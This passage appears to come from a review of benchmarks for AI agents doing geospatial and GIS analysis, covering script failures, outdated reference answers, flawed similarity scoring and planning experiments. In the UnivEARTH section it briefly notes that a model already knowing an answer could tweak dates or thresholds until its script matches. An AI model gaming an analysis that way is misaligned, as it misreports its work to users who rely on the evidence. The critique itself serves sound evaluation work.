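The third row is a date-window mistake, which an agent could make while fixing another problem. Suppose its script finds no usable images for July 2017 because of clouds, so the agent widens the window to the whole summer and takes the clearest image from each year. The 2017 image is from late August, after the harvest, and the 2018 image is from early June, before the drought has done much damage. The script runs without an error, but it compares stubble with a growing crop and reports that 2018 was greener.

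The fourth row concerns Landsat reflectance, which is stored as whole numbers that the script has to multiply by 0.0000275 before subtracting 0.2. The multiplier cancels out in the NDVI ratio, but skipping the subtraction changes the result. If the true red and near-infrared reflectances in 2017 are 0.06 and 0.34, NDVI is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. Without the subtraction it is 0.28 / 0.80 = 0.35. The script would still answer "browner", so a yes-or-no test would accept it. A test of the size of the change would reject it, because the drop is 0.11 instead of 0.20.

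### Why the scripts failed

The 2025 version of UnivEARTH tested ten models, with and without worked examples or rounds of debugging. o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for the best score, 33.0%. Even in the most successful set-up, 58% of scripts gave no answer because they did not run or requested data that did not exist. When the best models' scripts gave an answer, it was right about 80% of the time.

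Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the low scores mostly reflect how rarely the models wrote a working script. One common error was getting Earth Engine's dataset codes slightly wrong, such as writing LANDSAT/LC08/C02/SR, which does not exist, instead of LANDSAT/LC08/C02/T1_L2.

Kao and colleagues traced the failures in more detail for the 408 questions. The table shows what happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro's first scripts.

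| Result | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 36.8 |
| No images for the chosen date and place | 15.7 |
| Dataset name does not exist | 14.2 |
| Other error in the code | 10.0 |
| Band name does not exist | 9.6 |
| Script ran but the answer was wrong | 9.6 |
| No usable cells left after cloud masking | 2.7 |
| Invalid number | 1.0 |

Wrong dataset names, wrong band names (a band is one layer of an image, such as red light) and empty date windows caused failures on about 40% of all questions. That is over 60% of failures, although Kao and colleagues give the share of failures as about 40%. Most failures therefore came from errors about what the catalogue contains.

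Giving the model the correct names helped, though perhaps by less than the headline result suggests. On questions that use data from VIIRS, a sensor known for its nighttime images of lights, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 38.2% to 61.5% when the prompt included the names. Its code errors fell from 23.5% to zero, but its wrong answers rose from about 8% to 23.1%. These percentages seem to be based on 34 questions without the names and 13 with them, so the gain probably rests on very few questions, and the two groups may not contain the same ones.

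### Debugging gives more answers, not better ones

When a script failed or returned nothing, Kao and colleagues also gave the model the error log and let it try again, up to twice. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

| Model | Correct, first script (%) | Correct after debugging (%) | Share of answers that were right, first script (%) | Share of answers that were right, after debugging (%) |
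|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 64.5 | 72 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 59.8 | 79 | 79 |
| GPT-5 | 33.1 | 59.3 | 73 | 73 |

Debugging added more than 20 points to every model's score but did not make the answers more reliable. Claude's wrong answers rose from 15.7% of questions to 26.0%. This makes sense because a model got another try only if its script produced no result, so a script that compared the wrong months would not have been sent back for correction.

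Because the questions have yes-or-no answers, a flawed script can still give the right answer. After debugging, about 29% of Claude's answers were wrong. If flawed scripts are right half the time, then about 57% of the scripts that gave an answer were flawed. If they are right more often than that, as in the Landsat example, the share is higher.

Some errors are easy to spot from the output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once output a temperature of 1,723.29 °C because it had not multiplied the stored values by 0.01. An agent could catch this by checking that temperatures are plausible, but a similar check would miss an incorrect NDVI of 0.35 because that value is plausible.

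Debugging had barely helped in the 2025 tests. Three rounds of it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 32.4% to 33.0% and slightly lowered o3-mini's. The newer models were probably better at using error messages, although the questions and prompts had also changed.

### CBGB with 2026 models

Slonim and colleagues reran both benchmarks in October 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in a study comparing models with and without Google's geospatial tools. The CBGB results below are for the models alone and for Google's full agent, which can use Earth Engine.

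| Difficulty | Questions | No tools, 3.1 Pro / 3.8 Flash (%) | Full agent, 3.1 Pro / 3.8 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15 | 24.4 / 22.2 | 95.6 / 97.8 |
| Intermediate | 20 | 8.3 / 11.7 | 80.0 / 81.7 |
| Difficult | 9 | 11.1 / 0.0 | 77.8 / 77.8 |
| All | 44 | 14.4 / 12.9 | 84.8 / 86.4 |

The full agent does about as well on difficult questions as on intermediate ones. It answered seven of the difficult questions correctly (77.8%), but there are only nine. The models scored low without tools, which shows that they could not recall or guess most of these numbers, so CBGB still measures whether a system can do the analysis.

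The 85% to 86% results are not directly comparable with the 71% from 2025. Slonim and colleagues gave the models one attempt per question instead of up to three, but in each attempt an agent could make up to 100 model calls in half an hour, leaving plenty of room for debugging. They also did not require a script, so the agent could use ready-made tools when those were enough. The rerun therefore shows that a current system can answer the questions, but it is weaker evidence of how well a model writes Earth Engine code unaided.

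The test leaves out one difficult question because each attempt takes hours to run. The solution repeats a buffer calculation about ten times, and each repetition takes Earth Engine several minutes. Systems usually got the right answer if they had enough time.

### Reference answers that go out of date

Slonim and colleagues also had to change four of CBGB's reference answers, three for intermediate questions and one for a difficult question. The answers were right when first calculated, but the data had changed since. The European Space Agency had reprocessed images from its Sentinel-2 satellites, and in one case the published boundary of a protected area had moved.

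With the old versions of four of CBGB's 44 answers, a system that did every analysis correctly on the current data would have scored at most 91%. Someone who reruns CBGB from the original release could therefore blame the model for points lost to the old answers.

Corrections can also introduce a bias. If testers re-examine only the questions that their own system gets wrong, they will find the outdated answers that hurt it and miss any that help it. The safest fix is to recalculate every reference answer on the day of the test, which is possible if the benchmark stores the program that produces each answer. Slonim and colleagues published a step-by-step description of each calculation in their own benchmark, along with the date of the data, 23 September 2026.

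### Answers that models already know

On UnivEARTH, the same two models scored 86.9% and 93.6% without tools or data access. With web search and other basic tools, they scored 96.7% and 98.3%. Google's full agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.5%, lower than the same model with a search engine. The agent often tried to do the satellite analysis and ran into errors, while the simpler system mostly looked up the answers.

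Slonim and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates good systems from bad ones. They attribute this to the questions being drawn from NASA articles, which state the findings in plain text and which models have probably read.

Recall probably isn't the whole explanation, since some of the questions are easy to guess. One asks whether Cambodia lost forest between 2001 and 2014, and anyone who knows a little about deforestation in South-East Asia would say yes. The rerun doesn't show whether a model remembered an article or made a sensible guess.

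In the 2025 tests, the best model without internet access got 49.0%. Scores have risen a lot since then, but part of the rise may come from a change in the instructions. The earlier models could answer "inconclusive", and each such answer lowered their score. Slonim and colleagues kept that option but told every model to make its best effort, which probably reduced its use.

UnivEARTH is saturated as a set of questions, but it may still work as a test of coding, because Kao and colleagues give credit only when a script produces the evidence. Slonim and colleagues dropped that requirement, so their scores don't show how often Gemini 3.8 Flash would write a working script. Even with the requirement, a model that already knows the answer could keep adjusting its dates or thresholds until the script produces that answer.

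Adding newer articles would help only for a while. The 408-question set uses articles published up to September 2025, which later models may also have read. Models are less able to answer CBGB's questions from memory, because a number to two significant figures is harder to remember or guess than a "yes".

### Queries to spatial databases

Many organisations keep geographic data in a database and query it in SQL, the standard language for databases. PostGIS is a free extension that adds shapes and spatial functions to the PostgreSQL database. Writing a PostGIS query is like writing an Earth Engine script, except that the model has to find the right tables and columns instead of the right satellite.

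*GeoSQL-Eval* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the mistakes that models typically make. They invent functions with plausible names, such as ST_BufferDistance, pass arguments in the wrong order or of the wrong type, build polygons that don't close, and combine layers with different coordinate reference systems. Most of these mistakes produce an error message. PostGIS returns an error when a query compares shapes whose declared coordinate systems differ, so it catches some mistakes that would go unnoticed in a Python script.

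Wrong units can still go unnoticed, as with the railway buffer in degrees. The function ST_DWithin tests whether two shapes lie within a given distance. That distance is in metres for "geography" columns but in the units of the coordinates for "geometry" columns. If a geometry column uses degrees, a query meant to find schools within 1,000 metres of a river searches within 1,000 degrees instead and returns every school in the table.

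Hou and colleagues tested 24 models on a benchmark of 14,178 items built around 82 databases and the 340 functions in the PostGIS manual. The total counts each query-writing task twice, once in its normal form and once in a distracting form to test whether the model answers consistently. Of the 8,279 separate items, 2,380 are multiple-choice or true-or-false questions about the functions. The scoring checks whether a query is valid, uses the right tables and functions, and returns the right result. These checks make it possible to tell a model that doesn't know PostGIS from one that misread the database.

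Khosravi Kazazi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Questions to Queries*, tested a complete system on a smaller set of 90 spatial questions. Its five agents respectively interpret the question, find the relevant tables, plan the query, write it, and run and repair it. The system answered 79 questions correctly, or 69 without the run-and-repair stage.

One sample task is to find the weather stations in Pennsylvania. The planning agent found wrong codes in the column of state abbreviations, so it selected the state by its full name. A query on the abbreviation would probably have returned no stations, or stations from another state.

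The extra ten correct answers are a good reason to run a query before trusting it. But a repair stage gets most of its information from error messages and empty results, as with UnivEARTH's debugging, and a query that returns too many schools produces neither. The system also scored higher on these questions than on an existing set of 272 non-spatial ones (81.2%), but this doesn't mean that spatial queries are easier, since the researchers designed the 90 questions themselves and the databases differ.

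### Tests of single functions

Other benchmarks test whether a model knows particular libraries. *GeoJSEval* (2025) covers 432 functions from five JavaScript libraries that websites use for maps and geometry. The model writes code for one function at a time, and the benchmark runs that code on prepared inputs. This tests whether the model can use a given function, but not whether it can choose which function to use.

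*An LLM Agent for Automatic Geospatial Data Analysis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of test in a benchmark of over 18,000 single tasks and 1,356 longer ones in which each step builds on earlier steps. The tasks use 28 Python libraries. Letting models look up library documentation helped with rarely used libraries but could hurt with popular ones, because the search sometimes returned irrelevant pages. Lookup therefore works best for functions the model is likely to get wrong, which is consistent with the gain from supplying Earth Engine's dataset names.

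### What similarity scores miss

Running a model's script and checking the result shows whether the method works on that question. Because this is slow and requires the data, some benchmarks instead compare the model's code with an expert's.

*GeoAnalystBench* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 50 Python tasks of 3 to 10 steps each, drawn from GIS tutorials and academic papers. Experts carried out each task in GIS software, then wrote a reference script. Zhang and colleagues scored the models on whether their workflows were valid, how closely they followed the expert's steps, and how similar their code was to the expert's, as measured by CodeBLEU. ChatGPT-4o-mini's workflows were valid 95% of the time, but its code scored only 0.39 out of 1 on CodeBLEU. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small open model, got 48.5% and 0.272. Models had the most trouble with detecting spatial relationships and choosing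 the best site.

CodeBLEU normally averages four scores: the overlap in short runs of words, the same overlap with extra weight on the language's keywords, the similarity of the code's grammatical structure, and the similarity of how data passes between variables. If a correct Denmark script has 200 words and symbols, a copy that says May instead of July for 2018 has an overlap score of about 0.99 and scores 1 on both grammatical structure and data flow. Its CodeBLEU score is therefore nearly perfect, although it compares different seasons. A correct script that used MODIS where the expert used Landsat, with different variable names and a different order of steps, could score below 0.5.

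A CodeBLEU of 0.39 is therefore weak evidence of how many of ChatGPT-4o-mini's programs would have given the right result. The gap between the two models is more informative, because a model that leaves workflows incomplete will probably also produce fewer working programs. Still, a 50-task benchmark that ran the scripts and checked each output would have measured directly how many programs were correct.

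*FloodSQL-Bench* (2025) tests queries about flood risk that join up to three tables. It scores a model's query without running it, by converting it and the reference query into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measuring how similar the lists are. It doesn't run the queries because those that compare many complex polygons can take very long, and a time limit would be unfair because the same query runs faster on a better computer.

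This measure is likely to miss mistakes that change only a detail. For example, ST_Contains(zone, school) finds schools inside flood zones. If a model swaps the two names, the query contains the same words but looks for flood zones inside schools and finds nothing. Running both queries on a small part of the data, such as one county, would expose the mistake and take far less time than running them on all of it.

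## Experiments that change the tools or the planning and keep the model fixed

Most of the tests so far compare several models using the same tools. Researchers can instead keep the model, questions and scoring fixed and change only the tools, the instructions or the way the model plans. If the score then changes by more than it does between repeat runs, the model can't be the reason. The result may still hold only for that model, because a change that helps one model can hinder another, so the comparison is worth repeating with a second model.

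### Google's agent with parts removed

In October 2026, Slonim and colleagues ran an experiment with Google's Geospatial Reasoning agent, a Gemini model connected to satellite archives, maps, weather forecasts and public statistics. They compared four set-ups and kept the model fixed.

1. The model answers from memory.
2. The model can use Google Search, look up places in Google Maps, and run Python code that has no internet access.
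3. The model has all of the agent's geospatial tools and chooses each step after seeing the result of the one before.
4. The complete agent has the same tools, but it writes a plan before fetching any data and follows extra rules while carrying it out.

Under the extra rules, the agent should prefer a dedicated data source to a web search, give up on a request after more than three failed calls to the same tool, and use the closest substitute when the ideal data is unavailable.

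The tools come in bundles called skills, each with written guidance. The model gets only a skill's name and a short description until it loads that skill, because models tend to choose tools less accurately as the list of tools gets longer. Across the tests, the agent loaded 23 skills and called 62 different tools.

Slonim and colleagues ran every question three times in each set-up with both Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large model designed for long chains of reasoning, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer and cheaper model.

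### Open-ended questions

GeoExpertQueries, one of two benchmarks that Google built for the study, has 76 test questions based on problems that practitioners brought to the company. Another 25 questions are public, including one about how easily women in Sierra Leone can reach emergency maternity care, measured by travel time. A good analysis assigns each patch of land a travel speed, depending on whether it has a road, forest, a steep slope or a river. It then finds the fastest route from every 100-metre cell to a suitable hospital and counts the women who live more than two hours away.

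Such questions have no single right answer, so three experts independently wrote a method for each, without knowing what tools the agent had. One language model merged the three methods, and a second compared each run with the merged version and gave full, half or no credit. The second model accepts any method an expert would consider equally good. An agent that measured straight-line distances to hospitals would lose credit for answering a less precise question, and one that quoted a published figure from the web would get no credit.

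| Set-up | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Cost per question (Pro / Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | $0.03 / $0.01 |
| Search, maps and offline code | 2.3 | 3.3 | $0.12 / $0.04 |
| Geospatial tools | 50.8 | 52.2 | $0.51 / $0.17 |
| Geospatial tools and planning | 47.6 | 62.7 | $0.69 / $0.20 |

The zeros in the first row come from the scoring rules, which give no credit for anything a model remembers, so they don't measure what the models know. Geospatial tools raise both models' scores by about 49 points, far more than the variation between runs.

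The size of that gain depends on the comparison. The second set-up could not download a census table or a satellite image, as many coding agents can. Slonim and colleagues left out internet access partly because failures of outside websites would have affected the scores. The gain therefore measures what the tools add to a restricted assistant, and a general coding agent with internet access would probably score much higher without them.

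*GeoFaham*'s specialised system scored 0.940 out of 1 on 40 disaster-response tasks, while the best general coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, scored 0.879. The specialised system used about 7.5 times fewer tokens, and its largest leads were in choosing the right data and getting places and dates right. The comparison is between whole systems, so it does not isolate the effect of the tools. The tasks and scoring also differ from Google's.

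### When a plan helped

Planning and the extra rules raised Flash's score by 10.5 points, about twice the variation between runs. The 35 questions about natural hazards account for 9.4 of those points, as Flash's score on them rose from 45.6 to 66.0. Flash also gained 13.1 points on public health, although its scores there without planning varied a lot between runs. Its score on choosing sites fell from 71.4 to 65.6 with planning, which could be due to chance.

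Slonim and colleagues checked the logs for an explanation. Many hazard questions concern a particular event, such as a flood or wildfire, and without a plan Flash often tried to look up the answers. In a third of its runs on hazard questions, it started by loading only the web search skill. Those runs averaged less than 10 points, and most never reached geospatial analysis.

By a rough calculation, if the whole third averaged 10 points, the other two thirds must have averaged about 63 to produce the overall score of 45.6. That is close to the 66.0 that Flash reached with planning, so avoiding a bad first step could explain most of the gain. It probably explains less than this, because some runs in that third did go on to do an analysis.

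It is unclear whether the plan prevented those bad starts, because Slonim and colleagues did not test the plan and the rules separately. The complete agent's rule about preferring dedicated data sources to web search might have produced much of the improvement. With the plan and rules, Flash made 3.2 web searches per question instead of 7.0, and used Earth Engine on 54% of questions instead of 38%.

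With planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 3.2 points. Judging from the logs, Pro seems to have followed its plan and rules too closely. An agent writes its plan from short descriptions of its tools, before it has seen any data, so the plan usually leaves something out. Flash added steps or wrote its own code more readily, which brought its work closer to the experts' methods. Those methods often include steps the question doesn't mention, such as removing lakes and rivers before measuring the land available for building. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, age and how long they reason by default.

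The rules also sometimes lowered Flash's score. On questions about choosing sites, a search for shops or other places sometimes returned nothing. Without a plan, Flash more often worked around this by writing code or finding another source. The complete agent tended to finish its planned steps and use a weaker substitute.

Planning did not consistently improve scores on questions with one correct answer. On the Cloud-Based Geospatial Benchmark, Pro scored 84.8% and Flash scored 87.9% with the geospatial tools alone, and adding planning changed neither score by more than two points.

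### Three types of tool for one median age

Google's other new benchmark, GeoKTools, tests whether scores fall as questions need more types of tool. Its 220 test questions come from templates with blanks for places, dates and statistics, and a program calculates the correct answer to each. One question is which Nebraska county is farthest from Carhenge, a copy of Stonehenge made of old cars, and what that county's median age was in 2019.

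1. Fetch the list of Nebraska's counties and their boundaries.
2. Look up the coordinates of the centre of Carhenge, which is in the west of the state.
3. Measure the distance from that point to every county and keep the largest. The answer is Richardson County, in the south-eastern corner, more than 600 km away.
4. Fetch the 2019 census figures for all the counties and read off Richardson County's median age, 47.7.

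The first and third steps both count as spatial analysis, so the question needs three types of tool: spatial analysis, place look-up and public statistics.

This question requires little spatial judgement. Richardson County is both the easternmost county and on the southern border, so it is farthest whether the agent measures to county centres or edges, and even if it wrongly measures in degrees. The difficulty is finding three sources and passing the right result from one to the next.

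A model can also do fairly well without any tools because of how answers are scored. The answer has two blanks, and a language model scores each from 0 to 1 by how close it is. A model that remembers the map of Nebraska could name Richardson County, then guess that the median age in a remote farming county is about 45. It would get full credit for the first blank and probably most of the credit for the second. A model that named the wrong county would get nothing for either.

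The table shows the scores for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Types of tool needed | Questions | Model alone | Search, maps and offline code | Geospatial tools | Geospatial tools and planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 43.7 | 51.6 | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| 2 | 110 | 44.0 | 41.8 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 33.9 | 35.3 | 86.2 | 82.0 |
| 4 | 30 | 35.6 | 29.4 | 84.0 | 89.2 |
| All | 220 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 86.0 | 85.9 |

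With geospatial tools, both models scored 79 to 91 however many types of tool a question needed. Without them, the models scored 39 to 52 on questions that needed one or two types and 27 to 36 on questions that needed three or four. Guessing gets harder when an answer depends on several unfamiliar facts.

Flash scored 91.2 on the simplest questions and 89.2 on questions that need four types of tool. If each type brought its own independent chance of failure, the second score would have been about 69. This is good evidence that combining several sources does not by itself make a current model fail. It is weaker evidence about long tasks, because the benchmark counts types of tool rather than steps, and the four-type questions come from only six templates.

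Search and offline code did not improve on answering from memory, and they were expensive. Pro cost $0.58 per question with them, compared with $0.36 as the complete agent, largely because it kept searching for figures it could not find.

### What the Google study can't settle

Google tested its own product on two benchmarks that it built. Its staff wrote the GeoKTools templates around operations that the agent's tools support, so the agent was bound to do well there. The tools also produced a large gain on the Cloud-Based Geospatial Benchmark, which is a useful check because other researchers designed it.

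A bigger problem is that the score on GeoExpertQueries does not measure whether the answer is right. The judge's instructions tell it to ignore errors in the final numbers and not to penalise details such as projections and units. An agent that buffered the Bangladesh railways by one degree instead of one kilometre could therefore receive full credit for using the right method. Flash's 62.7 is best read as the share of an expert's method that the agent carried out. Slonim and colleagues make a similar point and describe the agent's output as a first draft for experts to check.

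The judge seems to apply its own standard about as well as a person would. Three experts rated 69 runs, and their agreement was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Adding the judge as a fourth rater gave 0.57. But 0.56 is only moderate agreement, so the experts often disagreed about what counts as a good analysis. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is also one of the two models in the test.

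The study also did not test refusals, because Slonim and colleagues removed clearly unsolvable questions and told every system to make its best effort. By default, the agent declines when it lacks a tool or dataset. On GeoBenchX, models differed widely in how well they refused, so an agent that does well in this study might still produce maps when it should decline.

### Planning with and without feedback

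*GeoAgentBench*, from April 2026, tests planning more directly by organising the same models in four ways. Its 53 tasks each end in a map. Forty are reworked from GeoAnalystBench, and the other 13 come from a GIS textbook and are mostly about water flow. Agents have 117 tools, and the reference solutions take 6.7 calls on average and at most 17. The four designs are:

- basic, where the model calls tools and sees the results, with no instruction to reason in between
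- step by step, where the model writes down its reasoning, makes a call, reads the result and repeats
- fixed plan, where the model writes out every step first and then runs them all without changes
- plan with feedback, where the model writes a plan and then works through each part step by step, retrying when something fails

GPT-4o compared each finished map with the correct one and scored it from 0 to 100.

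| Model | Basic | Step by step | Fixed plan | Plan with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 66.6 | 78.1 | 1.9 | 79.0 |
| Gemini | 66.3 | 64.3 | 3.7 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2 | 65.1 | 3.8 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 55.6 | 3.7 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.8 | 36.9 | 3.9 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 | 7.7 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 20.1 |
| Average | 45.4 | 45.9 | 2.9 | 47.6 |

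The table gives no version for Claude or Gemini because the paper's text names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its tables list the same scores under Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The designs can still be compared if each row used one version throughout, but the scores can't show how good any particular Claude or Gemini model is.

Fixed plans failed almost completely for every model, although the plans were not much worse than in the basic design. Gemini picked the right tools slightly more often with a fixed plan, and its arguments were nearly as accurate (39.9% against 43.0%), but its map score fell from 66.3 to 3.7. A plan written in advance has to include guessed names for files and columns that don't exist yet, and one wrong guess stops every later step. The failure therefore shows how much agents depend on seeing results as they go, but it is only weak evidence about whether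 planning is useful.

The plan with feedback is a better test of that, and the results are modest. The researchers conclude that it beats the other designs on almost every measure. On map scores, it beat the step-by-step design for six of the seven models, but the average gain was less than two points. It beat the basic design for only four of the seven, and Gemini scored more than 11 points lower with it than with the step-by-step design. The researchers ran the judge three times on each map but do not report repeating the tasks themselves, so many of the small differences could be due to chance.

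### How GeoAgentBench scores arguments

GeoAgentBench also measures how often agents supply the right arguments to their tools. For each step in the reference solution, its scoring program finds the agent's last call to that tool and checks whether the arguments are equivalent to those in the reference. The score is the fraction of reference steps that pass.

The program uses the last call so that an agent doesn't lose credit for a mistake it corrected. Suppose the reference solution to the Bangladesh railway question has six calls. An agent that first buffers the wrong layer, gets an error and then buffers the right one still gets credit for that step. If it never merges the overlapping strips but gets everything else right, it scores 5/6, or 83%. The program also accepts different names for intermediate files, as long as the files exist and the agent uses the names consistently.

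Claude scored 39.8% on this measure in the basic design and 54.2% when it worked step by step, so reasoning about each result removes a good part of an agent's weakness with arguments. When Claude also wrote a plan, its score fell to 46.1%, but its maps were just as good.

*GeoSkill* (2026) gives another reason not to read too much into low argument scores. It tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with different methods on Earth-Bench, the satellite benchmark where models rarely matched the reference arguments. A plain step-by-step agent got 58.1% of the answers right. Reflexion, in which the model reviews a failed attempt and tries again, raised accuracy to 74.0%, but the argument score barely changed, from 27.5% to 27.8%. Many correct answers must therefore come from arguments that differ from the reference, so these scores overstate the real error rate.

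### Repairing the software around the model

In *GISclaw*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the software around a model limits GIS agents more than the model's reasoning does. Their agent writes Python a few lines at a time and reads the output before continuing. The code runs in a sandbox, a closed environment where data stays loaded between steps. They tested the agent on GeoAnalystBench's 50 tasks.

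Their main evidence comes from problems that they fixed while building the system.

| Problem | Fix |
|---|---|
| Data files sat in nested folders, so the agent couldn't find them | Put all the files in one folder |
| Opening a raster returned a file reader where the agent expected numbers | Return the numbers and a description of the raster |
| Grids covering a whole city used up the memory | Set the grid size in advance |
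| Numbers stored as text broke the interpolation step | Convert them automatically |

After these fixes, success on tasks of intermediate difficulty rose from 20% to 80%. Success on simple and complex tasks did not change.

This is good evidence that broken software can hide what a model can do, but it doesn't show that software is the main limit. The fixes didn't improve results on the complex tasks, where success may depend more on planning and judgement. Han and colleagues also don't say how many tasks were in the intermediate group, so the rise from 20% to 80% could mean solving four tasks out of five instead of one.

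A clearer example from Han and colleagues is a task to calculate a vegetation index, in which the agent loaded a satellite image with a ready-made function. The agent's code treated the result as a stack of layers, one per colour band, but the function had returned a single layer. When the code selected the fourth band, it got the fourth row of pixels instead, with no error message. GPT-5.4 spent 35 rounds debugging the wrong values. After the researchers fixed the function, it finished in three rounds. The model, task and instructions stayed the same, so the function clearly caused the failure.

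The final tests used the same software for six models, and the results still differed greatly between models. The table gives averages over three runs. Output accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, covers only the tasks that counted as successes for the single agent.

| Model | Single agent, tasks completed (%) | Single agent, output accuracy | Planner and worker, tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
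| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 0.56 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.3 | 0.64 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.7 | 0.64 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7 | 0.60 | 93.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.3 | 0.40 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 52.0 | 0.55 | 78.7 |

GPT-5.4 completed every task, but its output accuracy was only 0.56, so completing a task did not mean getting it right. A model that rated the single agents' maps gave a third of them 2 or less out of 5 for task completion, often because the map had no legend, used a poor colour scheme or showed the wrong area. GPT-5.4's 100% completion rate is therefore not comparable with the 32.7% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored on GISAgentBench's strict file checks.

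### A second planner and an expert's outline

The last column of that table gives the results when Han and colleagues split the work between a planner, which divided the task into three to seven steps, and a worker, which carried them out. If a step failed, the planner could write a new plan up to twice. This setup lowered the completion rate for five of the six models, by 2 to 10 points, and raised it by 27 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the smallest. Han and colleagues conclude that extra planning suits weak models.

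But in all of these tests, the prompt already included an expert's short outline of the steps, so the single agent had a plan too. The experiment therefore shows only that strong models do not need a second plan.

Han and colleagues tested the effect of the outline on one model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It completed 47 of the 50 tasks with the outline and 48 without it, but its combined score was 0.114 higher with the outline. That score gives 40% of the weight to completing the task, 30% to output accuracy and 30% to how closely the code and reasoning resemble an expert's.

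An expert's outline would make the model's work resemble an expert's, but this can't explain the whole gain. To do so, both resemblance measures would have had to rise by about 0.38, and they averaged only about 0.64 with the outline. The output itself probably improved too. This counts against the claim that software matters more than reasoning, because the only change was telling the model which steps to take.

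Some mistakes came from a poorly chosen distance, not from the software or the order of steps. One task is to find the areas that a city's fire stations don't cover. The reference solution counts everything within 2,500 metres of a station as covered, a distance based on response-time standards. The models chose distances between 500 and 1,000 metres, and their uncovered areas were three to five times too large. A 1,000-metre circle has only 16% of the area of a 2,500-metre one, so the choice of distance largely decides the answer. A better plan would not have supplied the distance. The user has to state it, or the agent has to look up the standard or ask.

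### Tools, planning or spatial reasoning

Pothuri and colleagues disagree with Han and colleagues and blame planning for most of the failures on GISAgentBench. They checked that their 128 functions could solve every task, so missing tools didn't cause any of the failures. But they gave every agent the same functions, so their experiment can't show how much a better set would have helped.

Researchers disagree partly because the same mistake can be labelled a failure of planning, tools or spatial reasoning. On GISAgentBench, a forgotten CRS conversion can count as a missing operation, which is a planning failure. Google's buffer tool chooses a local projection by itself, which prevents this mistake, so any improvement would count as a gain from better tools. But the agent may have skipped the conversion because it didn't realise its coordinates were in degrees, which is a failure of spatial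 reasoning.

Access to data and reliable calculations made the largest difference in these experiments, as in the 49-point gain on Google's open-ended questions. Seeing the result of each step was also essential. Planning had smaller effects that depended on the model, from a gain of 10.5 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash to a loss of more than 11 points for the Gemini model in GeoAgentBench. Planning probably helps most when a question is vague enough for an agent to start in the wrong direction, as with the hazard questions.

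Agents may also do better when advice about steps is stored separately from advice about tools. In *GeoSkill*, this separation raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on Earth-Bench from 65.3% to 72.6%. The percentages fit a set of 124 questions, so the gain is about nine questions. Reusing past workflows doesn't always help. AWM, a method that saves and reuses them, scored 48.4% with the same model, almost 10 points below the plain step-by-step agent.

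Spatial reasoning is the hardest of the three to assess, because none of these studies changed only the amount of spatial judgement a task requires. Running GISAgentBench twice with the same model would come close to doing that. The first run would use the current functions, and the second would use functions that choose projections, repair damaged shapes and merge overlapping buffers when the question calls for a single zone. If the second run scored much higher, many failures that look like planning errors would turn out to be gaps in spatial judgement that a tool can cover.

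## Agents in working GIS software and in the field

In most tests so far, researchers chose the functions and prepared the data that agents used. GIS users at work usually have a large desktop program and files from many sources. There is less evidence about how agents perform in those conditions, and some of the newest comes from tests in which the agent operates QGIS on a screen, as a person would.

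### Operating QGIS on a screen

Six of the 146 tasks in *OSWorld-Science*, from September 2026, use QGIS with satellite or aerial images. At each step, the model gets a screenshot and replies with a short piece of code that moves the mouse, types text or runs a command. The next screenshot shows the result. Most tasks allow 100 steps. A program then scores the files the model leaves behind, with partial credit for incomplete work.

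Eleven models tried each of the six tasks once, and 13 of the 66 runs succeeded. Seven models succeeded at calculating vegetation statistics for zones on a map, the task most like those in the other benchmarks. Four succeeded at marking 15 aircraft with points, and two at tracing the centre lines of roads. None succeeded at aligning a radar image with an optical one, outlining every building in a scene, or grading the damage to 30 buildings.

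| Model | Tasks solved (of 6) | Average score with partial credit (%) | Runs in which the model's actions never took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 69.0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 68.1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 61.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 48.6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 37.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 36.5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 19.7 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 16.7 | 4 |
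| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0.0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0 | 0.0 | 6 |
| Qwen-CUA | 0 | 0.0 | 5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on GISAgentBench but scored zero here, because its clicks landed in the wrong place in five of its six runs. The instructions give the screen size as 1920 by 1080 pixels, but four of the models did not use that scale. A model that measures positions from 0 to 1,000, as some do, would give the centre of the screen as (500, 500) instead of (960, 540). The zeros therefore mostly reflect whether a model can click the right spot in this set-up, and are poor evidence of how well it understands maps. The top six models never had this problem, and 11 of their 36 runs succeeded.

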